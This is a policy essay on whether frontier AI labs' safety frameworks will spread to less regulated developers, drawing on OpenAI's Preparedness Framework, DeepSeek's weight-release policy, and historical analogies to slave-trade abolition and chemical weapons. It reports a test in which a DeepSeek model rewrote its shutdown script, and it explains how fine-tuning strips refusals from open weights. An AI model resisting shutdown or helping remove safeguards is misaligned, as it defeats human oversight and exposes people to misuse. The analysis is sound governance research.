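# Will safety norms adopted by frontier AI labs spread to developers in less regulated jurisdictions?

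## Frontier safety frameworks, open weights and what counts as spread

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download, published a policy of withholding the weights of its most capable models unless it can document a sufficient margin of safety (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Leading American companies have published similar policies since 2023. It is not yet clear whether developers whose governments do not require such policies will widely adopt them, or whether risk will shift to developers without them.

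General-purpose AI models write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Frontier developers are the companies whose models are among the most capable in the world. Their safety policies address a fairly narrow set of concerns. A model good enough at biology or hacking could help someone do damage that once required the resources of a state, and a model good enough at AI research might advance too quickly for people to supervise it. A frontier safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out which of these capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

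The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, lists twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. The list draws on the companies that signed a joint commitment in Seoul in 2024. Nine are American, and the others are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese or European developer appears. Social scientists call the spread of a standard of conduct to actors who did not originate it norm diffusion. Judging how far this norm has diffused is easier once the norm is defined.

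### What a framework contains

The core of a framework is a conditional promise, or if-then commitment, that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will take certain steps before going further. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe what else a framework needs for that promise to be binding. The developer must name the risks it looks for and explain how it would notice a new one. It must decide how much risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm, and translate that into two measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. A model that crosses the first may go ahead only if the safeguards reach the second. The developer must also choose its safeguards in advance and settle who makes decisions and who oversees those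 people.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has most of these parts. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. An area qualifies only if it could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Each area has two thresholds. A model with a High capability makes it easier to cause severe harm by existing means, and OpenAI promises safeguards before releasing it. A model with a Critical capability creates an unprecedented means of causing severe harm, and OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

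A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for such a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

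That threshold came into use on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was about to finish. It tightened the isolation of test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls. It did not announce a halt to development, and the measures were intended to let development continue securely. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary and wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

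Whether OpenAI's promise to halt had taken effect depends on whether failing to rule a capability out is the same as finding it, and on whether the new controls were good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI answered both questions for itself. The High threshold for biology is also loose. It refers to meaningful help to novices, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this wording fits a model that enables one novice in ten thousand as well as a model that enables all of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the broader complaint that the companies write the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and answer to no outside forum for the result. This is a fair description of the voluntary commitments, but it is less true of companies that now fall under European or Californian law, because those laws have begun to attach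 duties to the same documents.

Still, the August episode shows that a framework can affect what a company does. Within days of a test result, the company had changed how its own staff could use a valuable model. A norm of this kind is worth spreading even if it is imprecisely defined. A developer elsewhere would have to copy the whole process from test to decision, and the published document is the easiest part to copy.

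### Open and closed models

Copying the chain is harder for some developers than for others, for a technical reason. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, since the developer usually holds back the training data and code. Some arrangements fall in between, such as a service that lets customers train a model further without giving them the weights.

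On a closed service, a separate program, usually called a classifier or filter, reads each request and may block it. If the request passes, the model writes an answer, which another filter may check before the customer sees it. The company can also keep a record, look for patterns across many conversations and close the account of someone who repeatedly asks about nerve agents. All of this is software that runs around the model on the developer's servers and is not in the weights, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model without it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) writes that DeepSeek's guardrails sit on the service side and do not ship with the files.

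Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, recently tested how a DeepSeek model behaved when it could interfere with its own shutdown. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model attempted to rewrite the shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Judging the downloadable model by the filtered service would have understated the rate in this test by a factor of more than three, though one experiment on one behaviour is thin evidence for a general ratio.

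Refusals that a developer trains into a model do carry over to downloaded copies, because training changes the weights themselves. At first, a downloaded model declines to help with a pathogen just as the hosted one does. But its new owner can fine-tune it, which means training it further, on examples in which it complies. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the effort of the original training, and it can remove the refusals while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. Once one person has made such a version, they can post it for everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also cites findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can wear down a model's safety training by accident.

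The most promising answer to this is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a later owner has less to uncover. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that this can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may make the model less useful for legitimate purposes. A developer can also attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with the open-weight models it published in August 2025. It reported that even the versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its High thresholds. No developer can take back a release, however. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete copies, which puts off casual users, but private copies survive. A developer that finds a flaw can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it.

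The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run and skill to retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Releasing weights also has large benefits. Hospitals and firms can run a model without sending their data to anyone, researchers can study its inner workings, and poorer countries can adapt it to languages that American companies would not support. Open weights have also helped industries start. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The case for releasing a model too weak to be dangerous is very strong. For stronger models, a common measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A known flaw of this measure is that many small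 increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Closed developers' frameworks rely heavily on gating access, monitoring use and withdrawing a model if problems emerge. An open-weight developer that copied one word for word would be making promises it could not keep, so a norm would have to be adapted to spread from closed developers to open ones. In a framework written jointly at Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, Tse and colleagues identify where each stage of risk management relies on control that the developer gives up on release. They mainly conclude that open-weight developers should set the capability levels that trigger action lower than closed developers do, because they have no further safeguard if they make a mistake. This conclusion is more credible than the same advice from a closed competitor would be, because Z.AI has a commercial interest in keeping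 open release respectable and stricter triggers would bind its own products.

### What "less regulated" means

"Less regulated" is a poor description of China, the country most readers will think of when they see the title question. Chinese companies must get official approval before releasing a chatbot to the public, and the state polices what chatbots may say. In October 2026 the government also proposed export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow of open models, not a move to do so. But China has little binding law on catastrophic risk. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) covers risk categories and countermeasures in some detail, but it is guidance rather than law.

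The United States has the most capable models but no federal regime for them. Executive Order 14179, issued in January 2025, revoked the earlier orders that had set federal AI safety requirements. States have begun to regulate instead. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including what they do about models they use only internally, and a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, which matters given the wording of the Critical threshold.

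Europe has the strictest law of the three. The AI Act puts legal duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risks", and a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral, the leading French developer, has signed, but outside assessors rate its safety work as weak. A developer in a strict jurisdiction can therefore lag behind companies under looser rules.

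It therefore makes more sense to compare individual duties than whole countries. A developer in Hangzhou is more tightly regulated than one in San Francisco when the duty is to obtain clearance before launching a public chatbot, but less tightly when it is to publish a plan for models that could help make a pathogen. The comparison also has to specify what each rule covers. China's clearance procedure covers services that a company offers to the public in China, not a model file that someone in Brazil downloads and runs at home. For the safety norms at issue, "less regulated" can only mean that no law requires the developer to test for catastrophic capabilities, disclose the results and act on them. Much of the world is less regulated in this sense, including every American state that has not passed a law of its own.

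### Four levels of spread

If a developer in a less regulated jurisdiction publishes a framework anyway, whether the norm has spread depends on what counts as spread: words, procedures, behaviour or outcomes.

The easiest form of adoption is on paper, when a developer signs a commitment or publishes a framework, and the evidence for it is the text itself. Seventeen Chinese companies adopted safety norms this way in December 2024, when an industry alliance released their joint pledges. Reading such texts closely is still useful, mainly for seeing how much discretion they leave the developer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and found a median score of 18%. They also repeatedly found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most important steps, including a pause in development.

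A norm has reached the level of procedures when the tests have a budget and a place in the release schedule, and a body inside the company can block a release. Good evidence includes test results published with each model and access for outside testers who can contradict the company. An organisation chart is weaker evidence. Liu reports, for instance, that DeepSeek now has an ethics committee of at least seven members that must approve the release of its stronger models' weights, but the members come from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts by invitation.

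A developer's behaviour changes when it makes a decision that sets back its own interests and that it would not otherwise have made. Examples are OpenAI's restrictions on Astra and Anthropic's postponement of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027, which Liu also reports, to gain time for safeguards. For an open-weight developer, strong evidence would be a decision not to publish the weights of a finished model, good enough to sell, because of a test result. Even that would be ambiguous, because companies also withhold weights so they can charge for access, and a developer closing its models for commercial reasons could use safety as an excuse. It would be more convincing if the company published the weights once the risk had fallen, or held back a model that was dangerous and not especially profitable.

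Adoption in practice consists of both procedures and behaviour. Sociologists call it decoupling when a company adopts a written policy but does not change its conduct. The reverse also happens, since a firm may test thoroughly but publish nothing, and an outsider counting published frameworks would miss it.

People outside the industry care about outcomes, meaning whether there is less harm. These depend on more than the adopters' conduct, because people whom one developer turns away may go to another. The leakage rate is the risk added at developers outside the norm divided by the risk removed at developers inside it. If, hypothetically, safeguards at the covered companies stopped a hundred serious attempts at misuse and forty equally serious ones then took place with downloaded models, the rate would be 0.4 and the net reduction would be sixty attempts. At a rate of 1, the norm would have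 moved the harm without reducing it. Real figures will be hard to get, since Bengio and colleagues list the measurement of how severe and common these risks are among the gaps in the evidence. For now, behaviour is the highest level at which one can hope to observe the norm's spread directly.

### How norms travel

Political scientists have studied the spread of norms for decades, mostly among states. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few committed advocates persuade some governments to adopt the norm. The second, a cascade, begins once about a third of all states have adopted it, by their estimate. The rest then follow with less and less pressure from their own citizens, because they want the approval of their peers. In the last stage, internalisation,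 people stop arguing about the norm, as has largely happened with women's right to vote.

They also held that some states are critical, meaning that the norm fails in its purpose without them, and this condition matters more here than the fraction. A ban on landmines needs the countries that make and use them, and the signature of a country that never had any adds little. For AI misuse, the critical actors are the few developers of the strongest downloadable models, because a single one of them outside the norm can supply everybody. DeepSeek's late arrival may therefore count for more than several of the twelve published frameworks, even though the twelve may look like the start of a cascade. Any cascade among companies is also less secure than one among states, because a company can revise its own policy whenever it likes, while a government has to leave a treaty in public and usually has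 to persuade a parliament first.

The life cycle says more about stages than about motives. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), distinguished four mechanisms by which one government's policy comes to influence another's, and all four carry over to companies:

- Coercion: a stronger actor changes the costs and benefits until compliance pays, as when the British navy seized other nations' slave ships.
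- Competition: an actor adopts a policy so as not to lose business to rivals, as when a developer publishes test results because large customers have started to ask for them.
- Learning: an actor watches what happened to others and changes its mind about what works, as when a developer sees strangers strip the safeguards from a rival's model and begins to test its own in that condition.
- Emulation: an actor copies respected peers because that is what a proper member of the group does, as when newly independent states set up science ministries before they had much science to administer.

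In the notes to its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. That could be learning or emulation. One clue is whether the borrower changes what it borrows. TechNode notes that DeepSeek requires a model intended for download to pass its tests without the service's guardrails. A company copying a closed developer's policy for show would have had no reason to add that requirement.

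The mechanism also affects whether a norm changes what a developer does or only what it says. Coercion works only to the extent that the stronger party can observe compliance, and a foreign regulator can read a framework much more easily than it can observe a decision about a training run. Emulation is the most likely of the four to change only what a developer says, since the aim is mostly to look like a responsible company. Learning has more effect on practice, but it requires a persuasive example, and a catastrophe that did not happen persuades few people. Competition can strengthen or weaken a norm. A bank may insist on a supplier with a published safety record, but a developer that skips three months of testing can sell three months sooner to customers who don't.

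## Coercion by a leading power: the end of the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the largest test of using coercion to spread a moral norm. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807, and Cuba, the last important buyer, stopped importing enslaved Africans in 1867. The campaign looked like a failure for its first forty years, and historians still disagree about how much British force contributed to its eventual success.

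### The ban and the treaties

Britain had a great deal to lose from ending the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) reports that British ships carried 52% of the people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Hardly anyone in Britain still defended slavery on principle, but disapproval alone had little effect. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition discusses how many people who learned how the trade worked were horrified but did nothing.

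In 1787 a committee in London began to organise opponents of the slave trade. By 1792 abolitionists had sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. The House of Commons passed abolition bills in 1792 and 1793, but the Lords shelved them, and the war with revolutionary France then made any reform look dangerous. By the time a new government took office in 1806, the fear of revolution had faded. The government first banned the trade to colonies captured from France, which it could present as a war measure, and banned the rest in February 1807.

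Abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Several did so on paper. The United States banned imports from 1808, and France agreed to end the trade in 1815, Spain and Portugal in 1817, and Brazil in 1826. None of them accepted terms that would have kept slave traders from using its flag. In peacetime a British warship had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship, so Britain needed each country's consent to a treaty of mutual search, under which either navy could inspect ships flying the other's flag. Courts of mixed commission, with officials from both countries, would try the captured ships. Britain also wanted the courts to condemn any ship with obvious slaving equipment, even if it had no captives aboard. This mattered because only about one in three intercepted slave ships had captives aboard.

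Britain paid for some of these agreements. In the 1817 treaty with Spain, which Hansard reproduces, Britain agreed to pay £400,000 and Spain agreed to stop its subjects from buying slaves on the African coast north of the equator. Portugal had received £300,000 and the cancellation of a debt in 1815 for a similar concession. A speaker in the Commons debate on the Spanish treaty, also in Hansard, defended the bargain by arguing that other countries' efforts were "nugatory" while Spain protected the trade with its flag. That was correct, but slave traders could also use other countries' flags.

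After 1835 Britain relied more on force. It expanded its patrol off West Africa from fewer than ten ships to about thirty by the mid-1840s. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. When Brazil let its own treaty lapse in 1845, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which allowed British courts to try Brazilian slave ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and sent parties inland. Brazil had outlawed the import of slaves in 1831 but had not seriously enforced the law. In September 1850 it passed a stronger one, and this time the authorities arrested slave traders.

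Britain was more careful with strong countries. France agreed to mutual search in 1831, but public anger at British seizures led to the suspension of the agreement in 1845. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag, then backed down. It backed down again in 1858 after applying slave warrants in Cuban waters. The United States agreed to mutual search only in 1862, during its civil war. By then the treaty network extended across Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and parts of Africa. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes it as one of the first international treaty regimes.

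### New flags, new routes and old customers

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of slaving voyages, gives estimates of how many people ships of each flag carried from Africa. The figures below are in thousands, and the 1801–1825 column includes the last years of the legal British trade.

| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1826–1850 | 1851–1866 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Brazil | 673 | 1,161 | 1,300 | 9 |
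| Britain | 749 | 284 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 433 | 136 | 68 | 0 |
| Spain | 6 | 168 | 401 | 216 |
| United States | 67 | 110 | 2 | under 1 |
| Netherlands and Denmark | 80 | 19 | under 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2,009 | 1,877 | 1,771 | 226 |

British-flagged ships disappeared from the trade, yet the total number of people carried in 1826–1850 was only 12% lower than in 1776–1800. Ships of the countries that were withdrawing carried about 1.26 million fewer people, while Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships carried about 1.02 million more. If the decline had caused the whole increase, the leakage rate would be 0.8, but it caused only part of it. A slave revolution had destroyed France's richest colony, Saint-Domingue, and planters in Cuba and Brazil would probably have bought more people whatever Britain did.

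Flags are also an imperfect record of who ran the trade. Kaufmann and Pape report that slavers often used the American flag to avoid British patrols, but the database attributes only about 2,300 people to American ships after 1825, possibly because ships could change papers during a voyage. Some British subjects kept trading under foreign flags, and British ports continued to fit out slave ships. Late in the trade, some ships sailed under no flag (Eltis 2007, *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*).

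Traders changed their routes as well as their flags. Under the 1815 treaty, most of the Portuguese trade south of the equator stayed legal until 1830, so the British navy could not seize those ships, and the southern squadron did not match the northern one in strength until the end of the 1830s. Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues (2014), in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*, found that traders increasingly preferred the south. They count 2.8 million people landed in the Americas after 1807, overwhelmingly in Brazil and Cuba. About 9,000 voyages set out, and navies stopped fewer than a quarter of them. Patrols and courts together freed 181,000 people, or about 6% of those the traders carried off.

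Meanwhile, British customers kept buying what slaves produced. Until 1846 high duties kept most foreign sugar out of Britain, which cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to equalise the duties. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa had risen to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s. Britain was therefore paying for its largest anti-slavery patrols yet while its sugar purchases helped to finance the slave ships. British mills also ran largely on cotton from the American South, but this did much less to sustain the Atlantic trade, because American planters by then bought almost nobody from Africa. The enslaved population in the United States was growing, and a domestic trade supplied the cotton states.

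The fall after 1850 is the most informative part of the table. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried 1.3 million people in the quarter-century before 1850 and about 9,000 in all the years after. Spanish ships, which mostly supplied Cuba, did not make up the difference. They carried about 16,000 people a year before 1850 and about 13,500 a year afterwards. Other sellers had replaced a large seller that withdrew, but traders had no comparable market to turn to once the largest buyer enforced its own law.

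### What the campaign cost, and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape judge Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade to be the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' development aid without commercial strings averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, most of them from disease.

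People often misunderstand the figure. The historian Alan Lester quotes a campaigner for a naval memorial who claimed that the squadron alone took 2% of Britain's GDP in the 1840s. In Kaufmann and Pape's accounts, the navy, the courts and the diplomats together cost 0.05%, and the £20 million that Parliament paid slave owners for emancipation in 1833 comes to another 0.09%. Most of the rest is lost business (0.55% from the slave trade and its supplies, 0.54% from exports to the British West Indies and 0.23% from carrying sugar) and higher sugar prices at home (0.24%). The separate entries add up to 1.95%, but the published total of 1.78% appears to omit the 0.17% for lost exports to West Africa, perhaps because it overlaps with the supplies to slave traders. The estimates of lost business depend on how much trade Britain would otherwise have kept, so the total is much less certain than its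 two decimal places suggest. But it seems safe to conclude that enforcing the norm abroad cost Britain much less than obeying it at home.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence to domestic politics. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the established Church of England. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the Church and aristocracy that discriminated against them, and many believed that God would punish the whole nation for it, which mattered far more to them than lost trade. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, more than the gap between the two main parties, which ranged from 4% to 16% of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. Governments that did not share their zeal went along because defying them was riskier. Kaufmann and Pape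 call this a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, each side votes for the other's favourite project, but these saints had nothing to trade except their support on a single issue.

The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes in Parliament on whether to withdraw the patrols. According to the summary of their work in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), ideology was the dominant factor behind support for keeping the patrols. This fits the coalition account fairly well, since the Dissenters' leverage worked best on members who were already inclined to agree.

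Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the real cause of abolition was self-interest, because the sugar colonies were in decline and British capitalism no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the decline came after abolition. The trade figures support Drescher. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–1807, just as Parliament acted, and Britain's share of world sugar production then fell from 55% to 15% by 1850. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's thesis as discredited. Self-interest still helps to explain the timing. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points out that victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of invasion by 1807, and that British politicians knew the US Congress was about to end slave imports and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit.

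Accounts that cover only Parliament also leave out the role of enslaved people. Blackburn describes how the revolt in Saint-Domingue at first set back British abolition by frightening conservatives, but later gave Britain a de facto ally in independent Haiti. Eltis estimates that about one voyage in ten had a major rebellion, and that the expense of guarding against revolts kept the trade far smaller than it would otherwise have been. Hirsch, in *The myth of Britain's 'clean break' with slavery*, credits Black campaigners with leading the fight for the Emancipation Act of 1833. None of this explains why the trade collapsed in 1850 rather than twenty years earlier, but resistance did make the trade more expensive to continue.

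Eltis concludes that naval force could not have ended the trade alone, and that only governments in the places where people were sold or bought could do so. *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* takes the same view of Brazil and warns against treating the campaign as a model for today. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with about 80% of the reduction, but that figure counts the Brazilian and Cuban decisions as results of British pressure, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Brazil had left its own law largely unenforced for nineteen years and acted within months of the attack on its harbours. British pressure therefore mattered, but it worked by getting Brazilian police to do what British ships could not. Market forces would not have ended the trade, because slave prices were at record levels when it stopped.

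### Ships and model files

Britain could keep up this pressure because its navy had no equal, its targets were easy to see, and its voters were willing to bear the cost for decades. All three conditions hold less well for AI.

Even with naval dominance, Britain could coerce only countries much weaker than itself. In AI, the United States is the obvious candidate for Britain's role, since it has the most capable models and some control over other countries' hardware through export controls on chips. But China, home to DeepSeek and Z.AI, is much more like the France of 1845, which was too strong for Britain to coerce, than the Brazil of 1850. American pressure might move developers in smaller countries, but the norm would fail without the Chinese ones. Britain had also given up its own slave trade before it demanded that others do so, while the United States has no federal law requiring the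 tests it would be asking for.

Pressure from a rival can discredit a norm, too. French and American critics suspected that the search treaties were a pretext for British control of the seas, and French abolitionists had to distance themselves from their British allies. Chinese researchers who favour testing could be in the same position if the tests came to look like an American way of slowing China down.

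Slave ships were easier to intercept than model weights are. They were large and followed predictable routes, most loaded at a handful of ports, and the crossing took about two months on average for most of the trade's history. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy in hours and send without passing any port. Partial enforcement also achieves less against files. Every ship the navy caught with captives aboard spared a few hundred people from the plantations, so stopping even 6% of the traffic did a proportionate amount of good. Blocking 6% of downloads would achieve almost nothing, because anyone who gets one copy can make more for others. The rule on slaving equipment is a better parallel. Courts could condemn a ship for its fittings before it took anyone aboard, and a regulator could likewise look at the data centres and chips that a developer needs before it has a model to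 release. These are far easier to find than a file, but they show only that a company can train a large model, not whether the model will be dangerous.

The campaign also took sixty years, whereas developers replace their best models within months. Britain needed forty-three years to get Brazil to comply, and a power that took that long with AI would succeed long after the models it was worried about had become obsolete. Sustained pressure might still matter, because the norm has to apply to each new generation of models. The British accounts suggest that the main difficulty would be companies' lost business, since inspectors cost little by comparison. Abolitionists could make governments accept such losses because a fifth of the electorate cared intensely about one moral issue. It is hard to identify a comparable bloc of voters for testing AI models.

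Brazil's case suggests a more practical use of coercion, which is to press the government whose police can enforce a ban locally. For an open-weight model, that is the government of the country where the developer works. It has to act before the weights are public, because no government can withdraw a file that thousands of people have already saved. Brazil had no such deadline, since its officials could close a slave market even after it had operated for three centuries.

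The comparison is weakest on what the norm forbids. The slave trade was wrong in itself, and nobody needed a test or a threshold to recognise the terrible harm that every completed voyage did. Releasing a model's weights is usually harmless and often useful, and the danger is that a few people might misuse an unusually capable model. Abolitionists could demand a total ban with a clear conscience, but a country that used force against every open release would also deprive hospitals and researchers of useful tools because of a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

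## Stigma, treaty and inspection: the ban on chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons has spread further than the ban on the slave trade did, and with much less force. The treaty has 193 member states and only four countries remain outside it, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections (OPCW, 2023). The case is also closer to AI in one respect, because governments had to forbid one use of a technology without giving up the others. Many of the chemicals used to make weapons are also used to make plastics, inks and medicines.

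### From The Hague to Geneva

The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned poison gas shells before anyone had developed one, but only in wars between its members. Delegates accepted it largely because they did not expect it to matter, according to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, a study of why armies have so rarely used chemical and nuclear weapons. In April 1915 Germany, which had the most advanced chemical industry of the time according to Carnegie Council, released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders rather than shells, and its enemies soon used gas too. The Germans argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Death rates gave that argument some support. The Cato Institute reports that wounds from conventional weapons were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal than those from gas.

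After the First World War, people who wanted more gas weapons unintentionally did much to help the campaign against them. In Britain and the United States, chemical companies seeking tariffs and army gas departments trying to avoid closure exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated these predictions, and governments came under pressure to ban it. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts recommended treating gas like other weapons and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

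The Protocol prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteria in war. It does not ban making or storing them, and it does not provide for inspections. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others ratified it with reservations that limited their obligations to other members and ended them if an enemy used gas first. In practice it banned only first use, and the major powers kept stockpiles so that they could retaliate. The United States signed but, after lobbying by its chemical industry, did not ratify until 1975.

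Price and Tannenwald emphasise that diplomats could present each of these bans as a mere reaffirmation of the one before. They think the agreements of the 1920s would probably have failed without the 1899 declaration, which nobody took seriously at the time. That is a reason not to dismiss nominal adoption of a norm, even if it may take a generation to have an effect.

### How the Convention works

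The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997, extended the ban from use to possession. Members promise never to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). They can no longer use them in retaliation. Members also had to declare the weapons they owned and destroy them within ten years.

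Under the ban, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. The ban therefore covers a newly invented poison at once. But inspectors cannot check intentions at every chemical plant, so an annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 is the strictest, and a WTO guide describes the chemicals on it as having little or no legitimate use.

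| Schedule | Example | Sites open to routine inspection | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | The few that members declare | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Those handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | Banned since 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas that industry uses to make plastics | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

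Companies report what they make to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Companies cannot predict which sites its inspectors will choose. Inspectors give a Schedule 2 site 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to four days. They give a Schedule 3 site five days' notice and may stay for up to one day. They look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and check that production matches the declarations. At Schedule 2 sites they also examine records for evidence that material has gone missing.

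A state that wanted to cheat would do so at a site it had not declared, so the Convention provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused government may protect unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Yet no member used this power in the Convention's first two decades, even when governments publicly accused each other of cheating. An accuser risks revealing its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

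The destruction of declared stockpiles ended on 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last munition. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. The total excludes weapons that governments hid. Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War are still awaiting destruction. Many members have been slow to turn the treaty into national law. OPCW (2021) found that in July 2020, 119 members had passed all of the basic legislation, 39 had passed part of it, and about 35 had passed none. In most of those 35 countries, the reason is probably a lack of lawyers and chemical plants more than bad faith.

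### Exporters and chemical companies

The schedules cover chemicals but not the corrosion-resistant reactors and pumps that a weapons plant needs. Iraq bought much of its equipment and many of its ingredients from Western companies in the early 1980s, often legally. After United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iran had suffered gas attacks, Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their controls. The Australia Group first met in 1985 and now has more than forty members. It is an informal arrangement without a treaty. Its members require export licences for the same list of chemicals and equipment, and consult before selling something that another member has refused to sell.

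The Group made it harder to build a weapons programme while the Convention was still under negotiation, but it caused resentment. The Convention bars members from keeping restrictions on one another that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that they accepted inspections and still face the Group's export controls.

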